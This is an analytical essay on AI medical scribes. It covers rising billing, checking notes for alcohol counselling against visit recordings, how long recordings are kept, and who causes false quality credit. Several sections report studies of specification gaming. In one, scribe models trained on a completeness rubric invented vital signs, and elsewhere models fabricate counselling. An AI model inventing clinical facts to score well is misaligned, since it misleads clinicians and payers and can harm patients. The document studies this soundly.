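There is fairly strong evidence that billing rises after scribes arrive, but only weak evidence on how much of the rise is accurate. In early 2025, Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) rated the effect on coding accuracy as too early to judge. The institute later found that costs had gone up, but that doesn't show whether the codes were accurate, since accurate codes can raise spending too. Recorded diagnoses also don't always increase. The Massachusetts doctors with AI scribes recorded fewer depression codes,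 although their notes described more symptoms.

Some insurers have responded by paying less. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many high-level claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them. This could discourage careless billing, but it also gives clinics a reason to want longer notes.

### Whether saved time becomes care

Scribes could also raise quality scores by improving care. A doctor who spends less time typing has more time to talk about alcohol, and may notice more of what the patient says. Lisa Rotenstein, who led the five-centre study of 8,581 clinicians, enjoys being able to "really look at and listen to my patients", according to TechTarget. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, published in JAMA Network Open, surveyed volunteers at six health systems before and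 after 30 days with a scribe. They felt that it could help them pay more attention to patients' concerns, but nobody checked whether patients got more counselling.

In the five-centre study, Rotenstein and colleagues found that clinicians who received a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments (95% interval 13.7 to 18.3) and had 0.49 more visits a week. These clinicians averaged about 28 visits a week before adoption. If each visit lasted half an hour, the scribe would free about 28 minutes a week, and the additional half-visit would use about 15 of them.

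Primary care clinicians, who do much of the counselling that quality measures count, saved more time. Their documentation time fell by 26.9 minutes per eight scheduled hours, with no significant rise in visits. A clinician with 36 half-hour visits a week would save about an hour a week, enough for up to twelve five-minute talks about alcohol, so counselling could have increased.

The researchers didn't measure how clinicians used the time they saved on documentation. Total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes, slightly less than documentation time did, so clinicians probably spent some of the savings on other work in the record, such as answering messages. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* also compared scribe users with other clinicians and found that users spent 1.8 fewer minutes on notes per appointment. They had no more appointments than the control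 group, and their appointments were no longer.

Any improvement in care may therefore come more from doctors' attention than from saved time. A doctor who isn't typing can have a better conversation in the same twenty minutes. Rebecca Mishuris, the five-centre study's senior author, told Mass General Brigham that the modest time savings are unlikely to fully explain why clinicians with scribes report less burnout. Less mental effort during the visit could be part of the reason, and could help patients too. But the Massachusetts depression study found no increase in treatment.

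An earlier study raises the opposite possibility, that less time in the record could mean worse care. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Electronic Health Record Time and Quality of Care Metrics*, compared 291 primary care physicians in Boston. For each additional 15 minutes a day that a physician spent in the record, the share of patients who met the target was slightly higher on three of five measures:

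- 0.58 percentage points for blood sugar control in diabetes
- 0.52 points for blood pressure control
- 0.28 points for breast cancer screening

Cholesterol management and diabetes screening showed no clear link to AI scribe use. All five measures depended on laboratory results, vital signs or completed scans, so physicians couldn't have raised them by writing longer notes.

A scribe that saves 15 minutes won't necessarily lower these scores by half a point, because the study compared different physicians in a single year, and conscientious ones may both spend longer in the record and look after their patients better. An additional 15 minutes a day on messages was associated with a blood sugar control score 2.26 points higher, compared with only 0.64 points for the same time on notes. If these differences were causal, a doctor who used a scribe to move 15 minutes from notes to messages would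 gain about 1.6 points, while one who used the time to go home earlier would lose about 0.6.

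## Checking notes against recordings of the visit

An AI scribe drafts a note from a recording of the visit, so anyone with access to the recording can check whether the note is true. For a conversation about alcohol, a recording is much better evidence than the patient's memory or the signed note. A clinic that checked enough notes this way could estimate the recording rate, r, and the false-credit rate, f, which can't be worked out from its quality score.

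### The steps of an audit

Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, propose rules for auditing care from transcripts of visits. They want to know whether doctors follow clinical guidelines, not whether notes are accurate, but most of their rules suit both purposes. An audit of the alcohol measure could have five steps:

1. Sample. Draw charts at random from the eligible patients, including some with credit for counselling and some without.
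2. Extract. Copy out each statement that could earn credit, such as "Counselled on alcohol use", from anywhere in the note.
3. Match. Find every passage in the recording where the doctor and patient talk about alcohol, and time it. Do the same for the uncredited charts.
4. Judge. Two reviewers, working separately, decide whether the recording supports the statement, contradicts it or can't settle the matter.
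5. Settle. If the reviewers disagree, a clinician who wasn't involved in the visit decides. The doctor who signed the note can contest the result.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | The recording contains the counselling that the note describes | The doctor spends six minutes on a plan to drink less |
| Contradicted | The recording covers the whole visit and rules the counselling out | The doctor says "Let's discuss your drinking next time", and nobody returns to it |
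| Undeterminable | The recording can't settle it | The file starts ten minutes into the visit |

Misrai and colleagues insist on the third verdict so that missing information doesn't count against the doctor. They would also judge each visit by the guideline in force that day. For the alcohol measure, this means CMS's specification for the year of the visit, since details such as the AUDIT threshold have changed.

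### Turning the results into r and f

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients due for counselling and has credit for counselling 700 of them. Auditors check 200 of the credited charts and find 18 unsupported statements, meaning that the complete recording contains no counselling. The unsupported share is 9%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%. If another 12 statements were undeterminable, the share could be as high as 15% before allowing for sampling error, so the auditors should report those 12 separately.

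The 9% is the share of credited patients who got no counselling, whereas f is the share of uncounselled patients who got credit. Most uncounselled patients are probably among the 300 without credit, and the auditors haven't checked those yet. The auditors also need to check them to estimate r, because patients whose counselling was left out of the note will be in that group.

So the auditors check 100 of the uncredited charts too, and hear counselling in 20 of the recordings. Applying both percentages to the whole clinic gives this table:

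| | Counselled | Not counselled | All patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credited | 637 | 63 | 700 |
| Not credited | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 697 | 303 | 1,000 |

The recording rate is 637 out of 697, or 91%. The false-credit rate is 63 out of 303, or 21%, more than twice the 9% error rate that the auditors found among credited charts. Sampling error in the credited charts alone gives the false-credit rate a range of about 14% to 29%. The clinic's score of 70% is very close to the 69.7% of patients its doctors counselled, but 123 of the 1,000 charts are wrong.

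The general formula uses M, the measured rate, with u for the unsupported share of credited charts and v for the share of uncredited charts whose recordings contain counselling:

f = M × u / (M × u + (1 − M) × (1 − v))

The same audit results can imply very different values of f, depending on the clinic's score. Here u is 9% and v is 20% throughout:

| Measured rate (M) | Recording rate (r) | False-credit rate (f) | Delivered care (C) |
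| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 66% | 5% | 41% |
| 70% | 91% | 21% | 70% |
| 90% | 98% | 50% | 84% |

At the clinic with a score of 90%, half of the patients who were not counselled have a note recording that they were, although 91% of the credited charts are accurate. An audit of only the credited charts would make this clinic look as reliable as the one with a score of 30%.

### What a recording leaves out

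Care that isn't on the recording may still have happened. A doctor can examine a patient's feet in silence, and a nurse can ask about falls in another room before the scribe starts. A patient can fill in an alcohol questionnaire in the waiting room that nobody mentions during the visit.

In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) compared notes with recordings made by undercover actors. They also collected the paperwork that patients fill in on arrival, and if it contained a depression screen, they counted the screen as done. An audit of alcohol screening would need the same rule. Counselling is easier to check because the doctor has to speak, but auditors still need to know whether a nurse or health coach did it instead.

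Counselling may also have taken place on another day, and the alcohol measure gives credit for a session at any time during the year. If a man's October note falsely reports counselling at that visit, but he was counselled in March, the credit is still correct. To estimate f for patients, auditors need recordings of every visit each patient made that year. With only one visit per patient, they can estimate how often the note for a visit without counselling falsely reports it, which is a different rate.

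Working from transcripts saves time but adds errors, such as the misattributed statements that *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes. An auditor who checks a note against the scribe's transcript will miss any error that began in the transcript, because the two will match. Someone should listen to the audio for any passage that determines whether the clinic gets credit.

Misrai and colleagues note that speech recognition works less well for some languages, dialects and accents. Audits based on transcripts would therefore be less reliable for patients who speak them, and a clinic with many such patients could appear to have worse notes than it does. Video could fill some of the gaps in the audio. Fox and colleagues cite a study of simulated medication histories in which adding video removed almost all the scribe's omissions. But many patients who accept a microphone would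 object to a camera in an examination room.

The recordings also cover only some visits. Patients can refuse, doctors don't always turn the scribe on, and there are usually no recordings from before the clinic bought the scribe. So an audit can estimate r and f for AI-drafted notes but not for the typed notes they replaced, and explaining a change in the score requires both sets of estimates. A clinic could get the missing estimates by recording a few weeks of visits, with permission, while its doctors still write their own notes.

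### How strict the reviewers are

Two teams can listen to the same visits and report very different error rates. Fox and colleagues measured this using 115 notes from their audit of three commercial scribes. They had the same model judge the 1,295 possible errors in those notes under a strict and a lenient instruction, with the same transcripts and settings.

The strict instruction, from the main audit, was to reject a possible error if the note was defensible or the model was uncertain. The lenient instruction was to accept anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

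| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction from strict to lenient raised the accepted share from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the lenient instruction, Claude Opus 5 accepted 902 errors that it had rejected under the strict one, and it rejected none that it had previously accepted. Changing the model had a smaller effect but still doubled the share of notes with an error. Using a panel of three models instead of Claude Opus 5 alone made almost no difference.

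Nobody knows how many of the 1,295 possible errors are real, so neither 9.3% nor 79.0% can be taken as the true rate. The gap between the two rates was especially large where reviewers had to judge what a good note looks like. For text under the wrong heading, for example, three models given the strict instruction accepted 4.3% of the possible errors, while the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%.

Human reviewers have the same problem. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also cite a vendor's study in which counting reasonable clinical inferences as supported cut the flagged rate from 35.2% to 9.1% on the same notes.

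Much of the disagreement about counselling would be over brief remarks. Suppose that 18 of 200 credited visits contain nothing about alcohol, and another 40 contain only a comment such as "Try to keep the drinking down". The unsupported share is 9% if such comments count as counselling and 29% if they don't. CMS's definition requires at least 5 minutes, so 29% is probably the better figure under that definition. Under a measure that only required an offer of help, the comment might be enough.

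The auditors should therefore write down their standard before they listen to any visits. It should cover at least these points:

- how long the counselling must last and what it must include
- whether a leaflet or an offer of help counts
- what reviewers should do when the audio is unclear or they can't decide

If a clinic or a company that sells audits sees the results before choosing a standard, it can choose the one that makes the notes look best. The auditors must also use the same standard for typed and AI-drafted notes, or a change of reviewers could look like a change in accuracy. They could report results under both a strict and a lenient standard with little extra effort, since most of the work is finding the passages.

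### Software that checks notes

Listening to 300 visits of 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, so clinics will want software to do much of the work. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model calls to check 565 notes, or less than a dollar per note. A clinic would also need data agreements with the model providers, because each provider receives full transcripts.

The best-known accuracy figure comes from VeriFact, a system that Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues built to check summaries of hospital stays (*VeriFact*, 2025). It splits a summary into short statements and searches the patient's record for relevant facts. A language model then labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. According to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*, the published version agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements,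 while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

VeriFact compares statements with the patient's record, not with a recording of the visit. If an earlier note falsely says that a doctor counselled a man about alcohol, VeriFact could treat it as support for the same false statement in a later note. A checker can also have high overall agreement and still miss rare errors. If 95% of counselling statements were true, a checker that accepted all of them would be right 95% of the time and would find no false credit.

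Clinicians agree with each other much less about doubtful statements. Chung and colleagues found agreement of only 31% to 34% on statements that at least one clinician marked "not supported". Part of this drop is automatic, because selecting those statements leaves out all the ones that everyone considered supported. Even so, clinicians' judgments are least reliable as a reference standard for the statements that matter most in an audit.

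Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested checkers that compare notes with transcripts of the visit. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with an accurate note and a copy containing one error. All 98 clinician-written notes they examined had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript, so they corrected the notes before using them.

The researchers then measured how often a checker gave the flawed copy a lower score than the accurate note. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Eight checkers had rates between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Such a checker would be much more useful for estimating f, which depends on invented counselling, than for estimating r, which depends on missing counselling.

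Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but they still missed most notes that had an omission. One version caught 24.6% of these notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of accurate notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

An audit of one quality measure should be easier because the checker is looking for a specific fact. It can answer a question such as "Did the doctor counsel the patient about alcohol?" from the transcript and then from the note, and compare the answers. Nolan and Burke (2026) tested something similar to the transcript check in *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and a physician used a checklist to score 12 consultations between medical students and actors.

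Their measure of agreement, kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Each model's agreement with the physician was 0.89 on whether the student had asked about particular parts of the patient's history. On diagnosis, treatment plans and counselling, it was 0.62 for ChatGPT and 0.64 for Gemini. The models also credited the students with slightly more of those items (74% and 73%) than the physician did (69%). A checker with the same tendency would credit counselling where a physician wouldn't, and so underestimate f. The study was small, and the models worked from transcripts that one physician had made by hand and another checked. Newer models may do better.

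A clinic can't take a checker's count as its error rate, because false alarms can easily outnumber real errors. Suppose that 2% of credited charts are false, and that a checker catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the accurate ones. In 1,000 charts, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 49, and the clinic would appear to have an error rate of 6.7%. A person needs to review the flagged charts, and a random sample of the rest to find out what the checker missed.

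### How long recordings last

An audit is possible only if the recordings still exist, and many of them disappear within weeks.

| Organisation | What happens to the recording |
| --- | --- |
| SimplePractice, a vendor | Deletes the audio as soon as the transcript is ready, but may keep a de-identified transcript |
| NHS England's suggested wording for patients | The clinic deletes the recording once the clinician has checked the notes |
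| UCLA Health | Keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days |
| UCSF Health | Deletes recordings within 30 days |
| Microsoft Dragon Copilot | Stores files for up to 90 days |
| Commure, a vendor | Keeps audio and transcripts for 6 years |
| Jane, a vendor | Lets the clinic choose between immediate deletion, a set number of days and no limit |

The figures for UCLA and Microsoft come from the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* The others come from the organisations themselves: SimplePractice, NHS England (*Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*), UCSF Health, Commure (*Data retention policy*) and Jane.

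Most of these periods are too short for an ordinary quality audit. HEDIS auditors check charts in the spring after the measurement year, when a recording from the previous January would be more than a year old. A clinic that deletes recordings after 14 days would have to choose its sample every week or two and keep those recordings. It wouldn't yet know which patients will have credit by the end of the year, so it would have to sample visits at random and sort them into credited and uncredited later. It should also not tell doctors which visits it has chosen until they have signed the notes.

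Access rules vary as much as storage rules. At UCSF, only the clinician can see the draft note before editing it. Commure keeps files even after a user deletes them and lets authorised staff open them for legal and audit purposes. Neither policy gives outside auditors of quality scores the right to listen to recordings.

### Whether to keep them

Hospitals have legal reasons to delete recordings. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, attributes the deletion of transcripts mainly to fear of malpractice claims. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) warns that the files can resurface in audits, investigations and lawsuits. A patient's lawyer can use any difference between the transcript and the signed note against the doctor, a risk that *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*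 also raises.

It is also unclear whether a recording is part of the medical record. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance considerations and practical guidance for deploying AI scribes in healthcare* advises American clinics to decide whether audio and draft transcripts are among the records patients have a right to see and amend. McDermott's *All about AI scribes* notes that if a recording is part of the record, state law may require the clinic to keep it for years. Physicians in Canada have asked whether they must hand over draft recordings on request, according to *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice*.

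Privacy is a better reason for deletion than fear of lawsuits. A recording includes much that a good note leaves out, such as a remark about a daughter's divorce. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that relatives and friends who come up in conversation haven't consented to being discussed in a recording. A patient who agreed to a recording so that the doctor could write a note hasn't necessarily agreed to let an auditor hear it. NHS England's suggested wording leaves a space for clinics to list other uses, and an audit would belong there.

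Doctors also have reason to worry that managers who can listen to any visit might use an audit of notes to discipline staff. Misrai and colleagues would assign the audit to a body independent of line management and keep its findings out of disciplinary decisions. They also acknowledge that recording could lead doctors to talk for the auditor's benefit. A doctor might say "I'm now counselling you about alcohol" and move on, which would satisfy a careless reviewer without helping the patient.

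The argument for keeping recordings is that nobody can independently check a disputed statement without them. A recording can expose a doctor, but it can also protect one, for example if a patient denies being warned about a drug. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* adds that deletion can erase patients' own accounts of their illness. Two lawyers quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah quoted in Healthcare IT News* oppose filling the medical record with AI drafts and logs. But Shah would keep a separate store of system records to show that the organisation had managed the risk responsibly.

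A sensible compromise is to keep a small random sample of recordings for a short time. Misrai and colleagues suggest restricting access to the audio and deleting it permanently after a brief period for quality checks. The audit of 300 charts described above would need recordings from only 1.5% of visits at a clinic with 20,000 visits a year, if one visit per patient were enough. The clinic could delete them once the reviewers had finished. It would still face legal risk if it knowingly reported false credit, which is a reason to correct the reports rather than avoid checking them.

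### Undercover patients

Actors who pose as patients avoid some of these problems. In the New Jersey study by Schwartz and colleagues, the 59 clinicians agreed to receive four visits from actors over 18 months, without knowing which patients they would be. One staff member at each practice knew about the study, helped to schedule the visits, sent the notes to the researchers and kept the actors out of billing and quality reports. When asked, clinicians suspected an actor in 19 of the 217 visits, believed the patient was real in 73 and didn't answer for the rest.

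For each expected action, the researchers recorded whether they heard it and whether it was in the note:

| | In the note | Not in the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heard on the recording | Correct | Undocumented |
| Not heard | Fictitious | Unperformed |

When all four cells have counts, r is the share of the top row that appears in the note, and f is the share of the bottom row that does. Each clinician had two visits, received a report and a coaching call, and then had two more visits. Clinicians performed 46% of the expected actions before the feedback and 56% after it.

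Fictitious entries fell from 18% to 16% mainly because clinicians did more of what they were supposed to do, so the fall doesn't mean that f fell. Compared with correct entries, the odds of a fictitious entry after feedback were 0.74 times what they had been, and the odds of an action being neither performed nor charted were 0.67 times what they had been. Dividing 0.74 by 0.67 shows that when a clinician didn't do something, the odds of charting it anyway were about 1.1 times what they had been.

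For smoking, the same calculation gives 0.84 divided by 0.11, so the odds of charting an action that hadn't happened rose more than sevenfold. Both figures are uncertain, but the odds would have doubled even at the ends of their intervals that imply the smallest rise. The feedback may have taught clinicians what to write about smoking as well as what to say. Clinicians also gave much more real help with quitting, so patients still benefited. The study had no comparison group for these results, so other changes during the period may have contributed.

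Researchers know who an actor is supposed to be, which gives actors an advantage over recordings of real patients. Every clinician sees the same smoker, so differences in their notes can't come from differences in their patients. An actor can also report an examination the clinician does without speaking. No real patient gives up any privacy, and the method works whether the clinician types the note or uses a scribe. A clinic could therefore send actors before and after it adopted a scribe, and estimate r and f for the earlier period, which the scribe's recordings don't cover.

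The main drawback of using actors as patients is the small number of visits. Schwartz and colleagues averaged about ten per practice, which is enough to study a group of clinics but not to grade a single clinic. Actors also usually play new patients with a scripted problem, and a doctor may talk about alcohol differently with someone they have known for years.

Actors would be particularly useful for testing for errors that scribes are known to make. For example, an actor could mention that a previous doctor had advised him to drink less, and the researchers could check whether the note recorded that advice as counselling given that day.

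## Who is gaming the measure: the model, the institution or neither

An audit can establish that a clinic's notes record counselling that never happened, but not how the false sentences got there. Training may have made the model more likely to write notes that score well. The hospital or the vendor may have chosen templates, settings and products that raise scores. Or the model may be making mistakes, some of which happen to earn credit.

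### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, people judged from a camera image whether a robot hand was grasping an object, and the hand learned to appear to grasp it by hovering between the object and the camera. A reviewer who sees only the clinical note is in a similar position to those judges.

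A system is gaming an objective when it does well on that objective without doing what the people who used it to train or select the system wanted. The system doesn't need to intend this. If nothing in the training or selection favoured recording counselling that didn't happen, a false sentence about counselling is an error rather than gaming, even if it benefits the clinic.

Goodhart's law, which applies to measures in general, comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern observed in data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes how the authorities in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers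 cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The authorities counted tails as evidence of dead rats, much as a documentation-based measure counts notes as evidence of counselling.

Campbell's law adds that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and distorts the process it is meant to monitor. For example, a doctor might recite a counselling script for the microphone. Both laws can apply without an AI model, whenever a measure matters to someone who can raise it without doing the work.

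Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example with counselling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score | The top-scoring clinic probably records more generously as well as counselling more |
| Extremal | The link between score and goal changes at extreme values | Near 100%, most of the remaining gains may come from wording |
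| Causal | The organisation that relies on the score intervenes and breaks the link | A health system supplies ready-made counselling text with its reminder |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals responds to the score | A clinic adds counselling sentences to earn a bonus |

The adversarial type includes the "cobra effect", named after a story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A regulator pays for a high score, and the people it pays raise the score through a factor the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant. Payers want clinics to raise delivered care, C, but clinics can also raise the recording rate, r, or the false-credit rate, f. An AI scribe makes r and f much easier to change, because a clinic can edit one instruction instead of persuading hundreds of doctors to write differently.

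El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal. If a note falsely says that a patient was counselled, the sentence is useless when nobody reads it, but it does harm if it leads the next doctor to skip the conversation.

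### Training on completeness

Vendors publish little about how they train their scribes. The most relevant experiment comes from a team at several universities and Abridge, which sells a scribe. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, used open research models, not Abridge's product, and trained them in this way:

1. A small language model wrote 16 notes for each of 16 recorded visits, with an instruction to include only what people had said.
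2. A second model, the judge, scored each note for completeness. It gave 0 to 2 points for each of nine elements, including vital signs, the examination and the plan, for a maximum of 18.
3. For each visit, the researchers paired the two highest-scoring notes with the two lowest, and trained the first model to favour the high scorers.
4. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, compared the trained model's notes on 16 other visits with the transcripts and counted the inventions.

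In one visit, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked "completely normal". A note from the trained model gave a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other measurements. The judge scored the note 18 out of 18. GPT-5.6 Terra counted six invented values and 12 unsupported claims in it.

In a single run with an older pair of models, training on completeness raised the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs from 0.8% to 22.1%. This meets Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, because the notes satisfied the completeness rubric but recorded measurements that nobody had reported.

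The researchers also tested whether they could prevent invented vital signs by having another model revise the judge's rubric after seeing eight notes with their errors marked. When the eight notes came from the untrained model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs still rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. At the starting rate, eight random notes have about a 12% chance of including at least one such note, so the reviser would usually see no example. When the notes came from a model already trained on the flawed rubric, with extra weight on its rarer outputs, the final share was 1.0%. In a shorter run, ordinary samples from that trained model worked about as well. A vendor that checks only notes its model wrote before training could easily miss the errors that training will encourage.

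The experiment counted vital signs but not counselling. However, one of the revised rubrics includes an instruction not to credit plans that add "standard counseling" without support from the visit. The researchers required every rubric change to be based on a discrepancy in the eight notes, so the instruction suggests that the trained model was inventing counselling too. It doesn't prove this, because the reviser could have generalised from another kind of invention. The experiment also used an AI model rather than physicians to identify errors, and its main comparison had only three repetitions.

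Judges of this kind can also fail in other fields. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for cases in which a judge scores a criterion highly although the required information or action is absent.

A better reward can avoid the problem. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, all from Oracle Health AI, trained a model on two quantities at once. Recall is the share of facts in the conversation that appear in the note, and precision is the share of statements in the note that the conversation supports. Their reward was proportional to the F1 score, which combines the two:

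F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a conversation contains 20 facts, and a note records 15 of them and nothing else. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 75%, and its F1 score is 0.86. If the model adds one invented statement, precision falls to 94% and F1 to 0.83. Under the completeness rubric, the same invented statement could have earned the note two points.

Training on this reward raised precision from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%. These figures come from the same evaluation tool that supplied the reward, so they may overstate the improvement. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 also found fewer hallucinations and omissions in the trained model's notes, but rated the two models about equal on factual accuracy. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that customers could reweight the reward for preferences such as "billing completeness". If billing completeness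 outweighed precision, training could again reward the model for inventing statements.

*ResidencyRL* (2026) trains an AI agent in simulated consultations, with a reward that includes the quality of the visit note and subtracts penalties. So training on a rubric doesn't have to produce false notes. The result depends on whether the penalty for an unsupported statement is larger than the reward it earns.

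### Training on edits and billing codes

Vendors also have a large supply of notes that clinicians have corrected. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied edits to the assessment and plan sections of notes from 30,000 visits where clinicians used a commercial scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs didn't support.

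Many of those edits may be accurate. A doctor might counsel a patient about alcohol before starting the recording, then add a sentence to the draft. A model trained on the edited note, however, learns from a transcript with no counselling paired with a note that includes it. After enough such examples, the model may add counselling to other notes whose transcripts contain none.

Jeong and colleagues tested the general problem on hospital discharge summaries. No public collection of real edits exists, so they had a language model simulate edits using details from clinician-written summaries. Training on all the edits made the summaries of three open models less faithful to the patients' records. One model's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point accuracy scale. Removing the unsupported edits before training kept most of the benefit and largely avoided the loss of accuracy.

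Training on edits can also pass on the clinic's incentives. If clinicians add detail to justify a bill and a vendor trains on those edits, the model may learn to add that kind of detail for everyone, even if nobody at the vendor has thought about quality scores.

Brendan Fortuner, head of engineering at the scribe company Ambience Healthcare, said in *Cracking the Medical Code*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the company used the F1 score to train a model that assigns diagnosis codes for billing. This score penalises extra codes as well as missed ones, so it doesn't directly favour overcoding. In the introduction, the host says Ambience observed and addressed instances of "reward hacking", another term for specification gaming.

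The order of the steps may matter more than the reward. According to Ambience Healthcare (2025), the model first identifies the codes, and the company's "coding-aware" scribe then uses them to write the note. If the model picks a wrong code, the scribe could write text that appears to support it, and anyone who later checks the code against the note would find that they agree. Clinicians review both the code and the note, and the company presents the design as a way to produce notes that can withstand an audit.

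Two academic papers on medical coding also describe rewards for accuracy rather than revenue. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) uses an F1 reward for diagnosis codes. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trains a model to choose the group that determines a hospital's payment, giving full reward for the correct group and partial reward for the correct main diagnosis. But a model trained on past bills would also learn any inflated coding in them.

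None of these sources describes training on a quality measure. The closest is a remark in Fierce Healthcare's *Ambience launches AI-powered ICD-10 coding assistant for inpatient care* that Ambience trains its hospital model to "think like a world-class coder and quality abstractor". A good abstractor rejects unsupported claims, so the remark doesn't show that the model inflates anything.

### How buyers can select for false credit

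There is a good case for blaming institutions, since they receive the money and have responded to such payments before. After practices in England began earning money for giving smoking advice, the amount they recorded rose well above what patients recalled, with no AI involved. Today's templates can also insert a false sentence even if the model makes no mistakes.

A hospital can favour false credit without writing such a template or intending to deceive anyone. Suppose it tries three scribes in three similar clinics that each counsel 60% of eligible patients, and keeps the scribe with the highest counselling score.

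| Scribe | Recording rate (r) | False-credit rate (f) | Score | Wrong charts per 100 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 90% | 0% | 54% | 6 |
| Y | 85% | 5% | 53% | 11 |
| Z | 80% | 20% | 56% | 20 |

The hospital picks Scribe Z, which misses the most counselling and invents the most. If other hospitals choose the same way, Scribe Z's maker grows and its competitors have a reason to copy it. The hospitals' choices would then have a similar effect to training models on the counselling score, only more slowly, even if no company trained a model that way.

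Buyers usually consider price, doctors' opinions and how well a scribe works with their records system, not just one counselling score. But broader ratings can also favour fuller notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for clinicians' notes. Higher marks for organisation and thoroughness outweighed slightly lower marks for accuracy, so a buyer who looked only at the total would see an improvement. Ontario gave accuracy only 4% of the weight when it approved scribes.

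Revenue can also become a reason for a hospital to keep a product it bought for another purpose. Ben Shahshahani, chief AI officer at Cleveland Clinic, told The Cognitive Revolution that the clinic adopted Ambience's scribe to reduce burnout and then discovered that it also helped with coding and revenue. He also said that overcoding carries penalties, so the clinic doesn't want codes it can't justify. Such penalties restrain institutions only when someone can detect the errors.

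### Mistakes that happen to earn credit

A language model can make errors without any incentive to do so. It has learned what notes usually contain and will sometimes fill a gap with something plausible, which in a primary care note can be a line of lifestyle advice. In the experiment with older models, the reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8, found a substantive fabrication in 71.9% of notes before any training on completeness and in 90.3% after it.

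The errors in commercial scribes also look poorly suited to raising quality scores. In Fox and colleagues' audit, invented names, missing diagnoses and invented dates were among the largest groups of findings. Only about 3% of findings were counselling that didn't occur or negative answers to questions nobody asked. A wrong name would do little to earn credit, and a missing diagnosis could cost the clinic money. Tests on simulated visits found about nine omissions for every addition, which would be surprising if training for completeness had been very effective.

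This only weakly favours ordinary error, because the audit probably wasn't very sensitive to false counselling. The audit also found invented examinations in notes of telephone consultations. These could occur without anyone training the scribes on completeness, but such training would also produce them, as it did with vital signs. A low share of counselling errors is therefore evidence against training on quality measures, but not against training on completeness in general.

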